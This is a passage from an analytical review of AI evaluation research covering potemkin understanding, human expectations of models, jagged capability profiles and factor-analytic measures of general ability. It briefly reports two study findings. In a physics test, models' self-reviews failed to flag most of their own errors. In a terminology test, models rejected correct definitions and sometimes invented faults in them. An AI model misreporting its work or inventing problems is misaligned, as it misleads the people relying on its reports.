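| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Doubling the error rate makes sense if a model either knows the answer or guesses, because a model that guesses on 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions will get about 28 per cent of all the questions wrong. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models classified about 72 per cent of the examples correctly, not that they were wrong more than half the time. The version that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives an overall classification rate of 0.44, although the seven models listed above it average 0.55.

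The averages hide large differences between subjects. When the models had to generate examples, their potemkin rates ranged from 0 to 0.27 for psychological biases and from 0.22 to 1.00 for game theory. Each model produced only one example per concept, so its game theory rate is based on at most nine answers. The extra conditions may also explain some of the failures. For example, one task was to construct a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose an action with a specified probability. A student who understands that idea could still get the algebra wrong.

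To test whether models could classify biases, the study used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as correct. The models disagreed with that view in 31 to 41 per cent of cases, but some of these may be posts on which psychologists would disagree too. Game theory examples have definite answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, misclassified only 9 per cent of them but failed half of the game theory editing tasks.

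A correct definition alone might not convince a careful teacher, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter test that required correct answers to a few classification questions. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more such questions correctly. This happened for 19 per cent of concepts when the test was the definition alone, and for 40 per cent when it included four classification questions. They call the improvement modest, but the success rate more than doubled, and the standard was demanding. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time, independently on each question, would answer all ten correctly for only 35 per cent of concepts. The result is therefore better evidence for short tests than the researchers suggest.

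### Models that contradict themselves

A model might consistently apply a wrong idea of a concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5, or it might have no stable idea of the concept. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models, including two reasoning models from OpenAI, to produce five true and five false examples of every concept. They then asked each model, in a separate query, whether each of its examples was genuine. They again doubled the share of contradictions, so that 0 means complete consistency and 1 means no better than chance.

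The overall *incoherence* score was 0.22, meaning the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so for 32 per cent of its examples, and o3-mini, one of the reasoning models, for less than 2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on game theory in 52 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Incoherence is a problem for the theory of keystone sets as well as for the models. The theory assumes that each test-taker has a single interpretation, which the right questions can identify. If a model gives two words as an example of a slant rhyme and then labels the same pair as not a slant rhyme, no single interpretation describes its behaviour, and the test result depends on how the tester asks.

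The researchers also devised a procedure that needs no human marking. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. If the model answered correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marked the answers without being told which were meant to be correct. In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

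This procedure gave a potemkin rate of 0.62. The rate is doubled, so the marks were not as expected in 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound. Every disagreement means that either the answer or the marking was wrong, but a wrong answer that the model marks as correct is not counted. A mistake isn't always a misunderstanding of the concept, though. The model may have slipped in its arithmetic, the question may have been unclear, or the model may have written a correct answer when it was meant to write a wrong one. The 31 per cent is therefore a minimum for how often something went wrong at some step, and the share of concepts that the models misunderstood could be lower.

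The two automatic tests also rank the models differently. o3-mini was the most consistent of the nine models about its own examples, but its potemkin rate under the marking procedure was 0.66, worse than average. Consistency on simple examples was therefore a poor guide to consistency on harder questions.

### People who recite what they can't use

The potemkin paper's central comparison is with people, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They offer examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, and say they chose the examples for that reason. A critical essay on GreaterWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students do memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the paper has no method for proving that any set of questions is a keystone set.

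The objection is sound. Whether a correct definition is a keystone is a factual claim about people, and it probably holds better for haikus than for mixed-strategy equilibria. If students who could define a concept also failed 40 per cent of the generating and editing tasks, the experiment would show that definitions are poor tests for everyone, and it would give no reason to think that models misunderstand in peculiar ways. The essay's writer doubts that the human rate would be even 20 to 30 per cent, and concludes that the results are at least some evidence that language models generalize badly. (The essay also tries to undo the doubling, but it halves all three rates, including the two that the researchers never doubled.)

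The lack of a human comparison matters less to anyone testing a model. Whatever a correct definition would have shown about a student, it was weak evidence that these seven models could use the concept. A comparison with people would still help to explain the result and to decide which other tests designed for people to trust.

Other evidence for the gap between reciting and applying needs care because it covers only failures. *CORE* (2025) asked models to describe the concepts behind mathematics exercises they had got wrong, and most of the descriptions were accurate and full. GPT-4o, for example, correctly restated the rational root theorem, which lists the possible fractional solutions of certain equations. Most failures therefore happened despite a correct description. But interpreting a quick probe requires knowing how often a model fails after giving a correct description, which this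 result doesn't show. A model that could recite every theorem and solved 99 per cent of the exercises would produce the same pattern.

### Evidence from 2026

The potemkin study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and its rates apply only to those models. Failures of this sort can disappear within a year. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses a well-known set of negative results on AI reasoning that researchers at Apple published in 2025. He attributes them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious interest in the matter, but the critics Quanta interviewed also accept that negative findings may not apply to the newest systems.

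Some newer studies do find that a model's ability to state a rule does not always match its ability to apply it. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of events in worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so things move only while something pushes them. The models had to work out the rules from the events, write them in a usable form, make predictions with them and then review their own work.

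In the force-and-velocity world, 6 of 15 runs passed, compared with 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's mechanics and none of 15 in "Decay World," which has invented laws in four areas of physics. There, the models almost never predicted a change in the wrong direction, but they often got the size of the change wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a run contained a mistake, the model's own review failed to report it at least two thirds of the time.

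This resembles potemkin understanding, since the models could often state a rule that they then failed to follow. But the study is small and has a single author. Its scoring is also strict, since a run passes only if all of the first three stages do (Zhang scores the final review separately). A model that got each stage right 74 per cent of the time, independently, would pass only 40 per cent of runs. People brought up on ordinary physics might also slip back into it.

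*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from application more directly, using Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. For three Korean models, the share of errors due to faulty application rose from 37.3 per cent on the easiest version to 76.9 per cent on the hardest. When the questions stated the necessary knowledge, the eight models tested still ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent correct on the hardest version. The best models therefore had little trouble applying knowledge they were given, while others often failed to apply it.

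Definitions can be unreliable tests in another way. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were better at rejecting the false definitions than at accepting the true ones. The researchers had expected the models to recognize the official definitions almost perfectly and to miss subtle changes. Most of the models tended to look for faults and sometimes invented them.

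A tester who used only false definitions would therefore have greatly overestimated these models. But some of the rejections may be reasonable. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that specifies the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, and an expert could object that other kinds of learning systems have hyperparameters too.

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people and language models generalize differently. People had no difficulty extending a pattern based purely on the form of a sentence, while models did consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones. The researchers conclude that models rely more than people do on similarities of meaning. A grammar test that used only active sentences could therefore be adequate for people but misleading for models.

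These studies show that it was still risky to assume that some models released in 2026 make errors in the same pattern as people. None of the studies repeats the comparison between defining a concept and using it, so they can't show whether potemkin rates have fallen.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

Potemkins would do less harm if the people who use language models took them into account. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer from a model's answer. They describe these inferences with a *human generalization function*, which takes a question and a model's answer to it and gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

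The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about shuffled objects. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. People didn't change their minds for most pairs chosen at random, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change.

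BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict these revisions from the text of the questions. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank the first higher about 81 per cent of the time. According to its predictions, people revise their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. They also apply assumptions about human abilities to models. Participants who saw an unnamed model work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic sum. Given the same two questions, Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the economic quantity right and the sum wrong.

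Vafa and colleagues use a mathematical example to show how such an inference can make a better model less useful. Suppose there are 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A user tries each model on one arithmetic question and one multivariable question. When A fails the second, she decides to use it only for arithmetic. When B gets both right, she assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, as a person could, and gives it all 300 questions, including the 100 it can't do.

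| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if given all 300 questions | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers she receives | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers she receives | 0 | 100 |
| Error rate in use | 0% | 33% |

Model B answers every question that A answers and 100 more, yet its error rate in use is higher. Whether the user is worse off with B depends on how much a mistake harms her. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, she gets 100 points from A and 200 - 100*c* from B, so B is better when *c* is below 1. When *c* is 5, her total with B is -300 points.

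The researchers also prove that a reversal is possible for any two models where the better one correctly answers every question the weaker one does, as long as the better model gets at least one question wrong and the weaker one gets at least one right. In their proof, they imagine a user who asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. The proof shows that a reversal can happen, but not that real users often cause one.

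To estimate what happens with real beliefs, they scored eight models by how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched the models' answers. They varied how much mistakes mattered by considering users who would rely on a model only above different levels of confidence. A user who requires 50 per cent confidence treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good, while a user who requires 99 per cent treats it as 99 times as bad.

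| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score at 50 per cent and the worst at 99 per cent, where the much smaller Alpaca 7B came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the two models' scores at 99 per cent differ by only 0.013. That difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and from beliefs that BERT estimated, and the researchers report no margin of error for it. The finding that people are overconfident about both models is firmer than the reversal. At 99 per cent, the score is close to people's average doubt about questions the model will get wrong. On that reading,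 they would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a chance of just over 60 per cent on questions that the models then fail.

A smaller experiment in the same paper includes the comparison with people that the potemkin study lacks. Participants judged answers to school chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. They predicted what the same respondent would get right next more accurately for people than for models. Their confident predictions were usually right about people, but less reliably so about models. The human answers came from only 15 people, but the result is direct evidence that our usual ways of inferring what someone can do from a few answers work less well for language models.

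Researchers can fall into the same habit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that social scientists who use language models in place of survey participants may see a close match with human answers on one task and expect a match on related ones. It cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which had compared the models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

The survey behind the human generalization function dates from 2024 or earlier, and its participants judged an unnamed language model from a single answer. Vafa and colleagues expected people's beliefs to change as they learned more about what models can do, and recommended repeating the survey over time. Someone who has since worked with language models every day may have learned not to trust a model with simple calculus just because it can do harder calculus. But their experience is limited to the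 models they have used, and the next one may fail at different tasks.

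## Jagged capability profiles: what they are, how they are measured and what causes them

People misjudge language models partly because the models have different combinations of abilities than people do. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a model jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern, and smooth to the extent that they match it.

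A model can therefore be better at some things than others without being jagged. Most adults recognize faces more easily than they multiply four-digit numbers, and a model with the same imbalance would count as smooth. So would a model equally far ahead of people at everything. Morris and colleagues compare models with a population because any one person has gaps too.

### Where the term comes from

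Researchers noticed that AI abilities were uneven before they called them "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and far more for perception, which people find effortless. The word "jagged" comes from an experiment with management consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which described an uneven boundary between the tasks on which AI helps professionals and those on which it makes their work worse. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of this boundary. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which he used for unevenness in the models themselves.

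The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential. They got a spreadsheet that looked complete, along with interview notes containing details that changed the answer. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it.

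In the later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the consultants with AI completed 12.2 per cent more of the shoe tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and had their answers rated 32 per cent higher on average. (Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave the last figure as 40 per cent in an earlier account, *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, published on One Useful Thing.) On the brand question, 84.5 per cent of the consultants without AI were right, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who also had the instruction. The recommendations written with AI still got higher ratings for coherence.

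The results show that such a boundary existed and that experienced professionals often couldn't tell where it was. They don't show how many tasks lay beyond it, because the researchers adjusted the tasks in advance to fall on the intended side and included only one question beyond the boundary. The researchers also measured people working with GPT-4, not the model alone. A consultant who ignored GPT-4 would have lost nothing on the brand question, so the drop reflects misplaced trust as well as GPT-4's weakness.

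### An index from two tasks

To measure jaggedness, Morris and colleagues first convert each of a model's scores into a *z-score* by subtracting the human average and dividing by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. They cap the z-scores, for instance at 3 and -3, so that a single vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the others. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all the tasks. It is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

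Their worked example compares two Google models on the 15 problems of the AIME mathematics contest and on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | -1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-scores average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so its *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's average 1.38, and each lies 0.91 from that average, so its *J* is 0.91. By these measures, the newer model is better overall, and its profile is smoother because it improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics.

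With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers to illustrate the method, without endorsing the two benchmarks, and leave the measurement of real models to later research. Treating *J* as a measure of a model's whole profile would be a quick-probe argument, with two benchmarks standing for everything the model can do. The example is small enough to show how much the result depends on the tester's choices.

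| Calculation | *J*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | *J*, Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 1.50 | 0.91 | -0.60 |
| Mathematics compared with ordinary adults | 2.01 | 1.26 | -0.75 |
| A third task added, with both models at -2 | 1.70 | 1.76 | +0.06 |

The second row uses a different human baseline for mathematics. The AIME average comes from people who had qualified for a difficult contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from people in general. Most ordinary adults would solve few AIME problems, so compared with them, both models would reach the cap of 3 in mathematics and look more jagged. The third row adds an imaginary task on which both models score two standard deviations below the human average, which turns the fall in *J* into a slight rise.

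The maximum possible scores also affect *J*. A model with perfect results on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47 rather than zero, because 15 out of 15 in mathematics is 2.50 standard deviations above the average contestant, while 100 per cent on the puzzles is only 1.57 above the average person. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum in mathematics but had far more room to improve on the puzzles. Almost any model that came closer to perfect scores on both would therefore have had a lower *J*, whether or not its other abilities had become more even.

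It is also hard to say what counts as a high *J*. People have uneven skills, so they have a *J* too. If skill in contest mathematics and skill at visual puzzles were unrelated among people, and both were normally distributed, about one person in five would have a *J* of at least 0.91 on two such tasks, and one in 30 would have at least 1.50. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures would be about one in 14 and one in 380. Gemini 3 Pro might therefore be no more uneven on these two tests than many people.

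A longer list of tasks would make the index less fragile, but someone still has to choose the list, and the same model could have a different *J* on different lists. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds. The first lists cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. It has only ten or twenty entries, but nobody has established that scores on these abilities predict how well a model does practical work. The second lists practical skills, which are easier to interpret, but it can be very long. The European classification they cite has about 14,000 skills. The third lists the tasks people actually use AI for, which change as the models and the economy do.

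### Gaps that users can't see

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, looks at unevenness on a smaller scale. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Under his definition, a model is jagged if its reliability varies from task to task and the user can't see how. The definition doesn't involve a comparison with people.

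In his mathematical model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. If two neighboring known points are a distance *X* apart, the expected squared error at a distance *a* from one of them is *a*(*X* - *a*)/*X*. This is zero at the known points, rises to *X*/4 halfway between them, and averages *X*/6 over the gap. Longer gaps are worse because they contain more tasks and have a larger average error.

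Gans illustrates the effect with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, the longer ones being more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance on long spans, so the span beneath her averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If the highest average she will accept is 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though an engineer who averaged the spans would call it safe. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

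Gans concludes that benchmark averages can make a model look safer than users will find it. That follows only if the benchmark gives every gap equal weight, as the engineer did. A tester who picked random places on the bridge would land on long spans 80 per cent of the time and would also get an average of 6.8 metres. Sampling at random from the tasks users bring, which is the condition behind Shieber's bound, removes this bias. But a user still wouldn't know whether her task falls in a long gap or a short one. If she did, she could use the model only for tasks in short gaps, and a model too unreliable for general use would still be worth having.

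The bridge also suggests why larger models might remain uneven. If builders double the number of pylons by halving every span, the spans are 1 and 4 metres long. The average span beneath the walker falls to 3.4 metres, but she still spends 80 per cent of the distance on the longer spans. Gans therefore expects scaling to raise reliability without changing its shape. This depends on his assumption that new knowledge is spread evenly. If builders instead put all those new pylons in the long spans, no span would be longer than 2.7 metres. Whether models become more even may therefore depend on whether developers know where the gaps are and focus on them.

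### Training pressure and half-learned steps

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, trace jaggedness to how training distributes effort across skills. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small updates, each of which reduces its errors on the training objective. Updates that strengthen a heavily rewarded skill happen constantly, while a skill that hardly affects the objective improves little. Because computing power and time are limited, effort used on one skill isn't available for another, unless the two overlap enough that progress in one helps the other.

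The idea is plausible, but Shu and Wei support it with mathematics and no experiment. Their central theorem, that concentrated training must produce uneven gains, is too strong as stated. A skill that improves twice as fast per unit of training needs only half as much training to gain the same amount. If every skill responds equally to training, the conclusion does hold, but then it nearly restates the assumption. Their predictions are more useful because they are testable. One is that uneven training pressure early on should predict uneven abilities later, and another is that adding an explicit training objective for a neglected skill should revive it.

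Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for causes in a task small enough to check completely. A small neural network sees a series of boards, each with four weights placed among five slots. A board is low, neutral or high depending on the total weight in its first slot. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the next board. With the switch off, the chances that the next board is low, neutral or high are 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and with the switch on they are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Good predictions therefore require the intermediate step of working out whether each board is low, neutral or high.

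Networks that learned only from the predictions had a very small average error, but on some specially constructed series, each of the three networks misplaced about 25 percentage points of probability. The switch's two settings differ by the same amount, so these predictions were about as bad as predictions made for the wrong setting.

In a later round, Tsiokos checked three networks on all 24,435 possible boards and found 473 misreadings of the category, 433 of them involving a first-slot total close to a boundary between categories. The networks had learned the intermediate step only approximately, though well enough to be right on nearly every board. A separate classifier could read the first slot's total from the networks' internal state on 97 to 98 per cent of boards, but only on 5 to 10 per cent for the slots that didn't affect the prediction.

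Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to report the totals but didn't use those reports to make predictions. Connecting the reports to the predictions reduced misreadings by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Networks that received the exact totals misread at most two boards when each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 when the totals were given as ordinary numbers. Further training could also destroy what a network had learned. Networks that had computed every total correctly got at most 13 of 128 boards right after a single update aimed only at better predictions.

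These comparisons used identical training data, so gaps in that data, the cause in Gans's model, can't explain all the failures. A language model could fail in a similar way if it learns to solve equations from their answers and picks up the arithmetic only approximately. But Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 parameters, he trained only three for each condition, and he couldn't explain 19 of the 42 failing series he diagnosed. He leaves open whether large systems fail for the same reasons.

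### What an easy mistake shows

People often take a silly mistake as proof that a model can't do anything difficult. The best-known mistakes have become a joke. HumanBench, a website described in ASCII.jp's *あなたをAIに例えると「何億パラメータ」？*, tests people on questions that AI systems have famously got wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" and whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

Another of its questions is whether a man who wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk or drive there. He has to drive, because the car must be there. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială* describes a test from February 2026 in which 42 of 53 models told him to walk when first asked. GPT-5 answered correctly, but the newer GPT-5.1 did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, also answered correctly, while the much stronger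 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Two models from Perplexity reached the right answer by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving.

If a person got the car-wash question wrong, that would be strong evidence that they couldn't solve contest mathematics. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who can solve contest mathematics would get the question wrong, and one in 20 of those who can't. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds against mathematical ability by 50. If 75 per cent of mathematically strong models and 85 per cent of weak ones get it wrong, a model's wrong answer multiplies those odds by only 1.13. Inferring low ability from failure on an easy question assumes that models find the same questions easy or hard as people do. Inferring general ability from success on a hard question relies on the same assumption, so anyone who rejects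 one inference because models are jagged has to reject both.

The mistakes that become famous are also a biased sample, because people try many easy questions and mostly share the ones that models get wrong. Some questions are easy for people for reasons that don't apply to models. A language model receives text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so its input doesn't directly show the individual r's in a word, which a human reader can see and count.

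One clear failure on an easy task refutes the claim that a system can do everything a person can. If a model regularly gets a kind of question wrong, that is a reason not to rely on it for similar questions. But these mistakes don't show how well the model will do at unrelated work.

Scores on a benchmark of easy questions confirm this. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a set of 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people without special knowledge averaged 83.7 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4 per cent in SimpleBench's November 2025 rankings. The same model scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, a mathematics contest, more than twice the average of people who had qualified for it. Someone who judged the model by the easy questions alone would have expected it to be poor at mathematics.

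By November 2026 even the failures on that benchmark had become much rarer. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives the leading model, Claude Fable, 81.9 per cent, which is 1.8 points below the human average. Despite the title, that gap doesn't establish that people are still ahead, because the standard error of a score like Claude Fable's on 213 questions is about 2.6 points and the human average comes from only nine people.

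### Are profiles becoming smoother?

Scores on simple questions are good evidence that models are improving in areas where they were weak. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42 points below people in an early round of SimpleBench, and the best model's score is now within the margin of error of theirs. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that frontier models made significant progress within six months on Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions that tests whether models answer consistently when the wording changes slightly. Models have also become much better at some unfamiliar puzzles. R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared, and that GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9 per cent with a memory aid made by its developer.

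Large gaps remain elsewhere, and some of the strongest models of 2026 show the imbalance that Moravec described. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report from October, describes a test by Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian with 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room has unspoken authority. People got 93.1 per cent right, GPT-6 Astra 53.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6 per cent. The testers attributed 94 per cent of more than 8,500 wrong answers to models missing something visible, and 5 per cent to faulty reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help.

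Complaints about the newest systems also describe jagged capabilities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 commentary, thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. These are one experienced user's impressions, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative too.

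Other apparent evidence of jaggedness is weaker. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The stronger models' idea counts varied more from question to question. But a model that averages 30 ideas has far more room to vary than one that averages three, so its unevenness relative to its average may be no greater. The study also used models from 2025 and earlier. Its finding that different models excel in different sciences is more convincing, because combinations of models produced more ideas than any single model.

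The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in June 2026, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of 91 tasks. Each task imitated part of a project lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The article gives no human score for comparison. If most professionals would also miss at least one requirement, the result shows that the tasks are hard and the marking is strict, not that the model's capability profile differs from theirs.

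Rapid progress on hard tests doesn't show whether models are becoming more or less jagged. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. That gain would make models more jagged if their everyday abilities improved more slowly, and smoother if those abilities improved faster.

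Morris and colleagues expect models to remain jagged, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses. We can't yet tell from tests which will happen, because the choice of questions can make models look either less or more jagged than they are. Developers can train on any type of question that has become notorious, so scores on an old test may rise while similar weaknesses remain elsewhere. The builders of new tests, on the other hand, look for failures. Google is running a public competition for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and a test that is continually updated with such questions will always contain weaknesses, however few are left. To measure the trend, someone would have to fix a broad list of tasks in advance, keep the questions secret, test a large group of people on them, and then calculate *J* for each new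 generation of models.

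## Predicting untested tasks: one general ability or several

A model's abilities can be uneven and still be predictable. If the models that are good at mathematics are also the ones that are good at programming, a tester can infer a lot about how well a new model programs from its mathematics score, even if every model is very bad at reading maps. This is the best defence of quick probes for language models. It assumes only that scores on different tests are correlated across models, not that models resemble people.

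Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark from another field therefore predicts a model's ranking nearly as well as one from the same field.

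If we treat 0.73 as an ordinary correlation between bell-shaped sets of scores, a model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark would be expected to score 0.73 standard deviations above average on the other, with a typical error of about 0.68. Someone who knew nothing about the model would guess the average, with a typical error of 1. Knowing one score therefore cuts the error by about a third, which helps in choosing between models, but a model's other score could still be far from the prediction.

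### Finding a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a *general factor*, a single quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. Factor analysis is the method for estimating such quantities. In its simplest version, with one factor, a model's score on test *i* is

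x_i = L_i f + e_i

Here x_i is the score in standard deviations above or below average, and *f* is the model's position on the factor. L_i is the test's *loading*, which measures how strongly the factor affects scores on that test. e_i is the combined effect of everything else, including luck and any skill that only this test requires.

If these leftovers are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst who has only the correlations can recover the loadings from them. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 gives 0.81, the square of the largest loading. A squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so here the factor explains 81, 64 and 49 per cent of the variance in the three tests, or 65 per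 cent on average.

A single factor can usually reproduce the correlations among three tests. With four or more, there may be no set of loadings on one factor that fits, and the analyst then adds more factors. A common rule for when to stop adding them is *parallel analysis*, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the matching factor in random numbers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one study that found three factors in 29 language models and another that found eight in 60. Zhu thinks the number of factors depends as much on the stopping rule as on the data.

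Many researchers use *principal component analysis*, which is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the next such sum, and so on. It has no separate term for error, so its percentages of variance aren't directly comparable with those of factor analysis. Neither method can identify what the first factor or component represents. It could be an ability, or anything else that raises all the scores together, such as a model's size.

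### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the ability of whoever takes it, so 60 per cent on a hard benchmark may be a better result than 80 per cent on an easy one. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, psychologists developed *item response theory* to distinguish true ability from test difficulty. The theory places both on one scale. If θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the difficulty of an item, the probability of a correct answer is

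1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50 per cent. The number *a* is the item's *discrimination*, and a larger value makes the probability rise more steeply with ability. If *a* is 1, the probability is 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88 per cent when ability is two units above. For multiple-choice questions, analysts often add a term for guessing, which keeps the probability from falling below 20 per cent when there are five options.

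Under this theory, two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores

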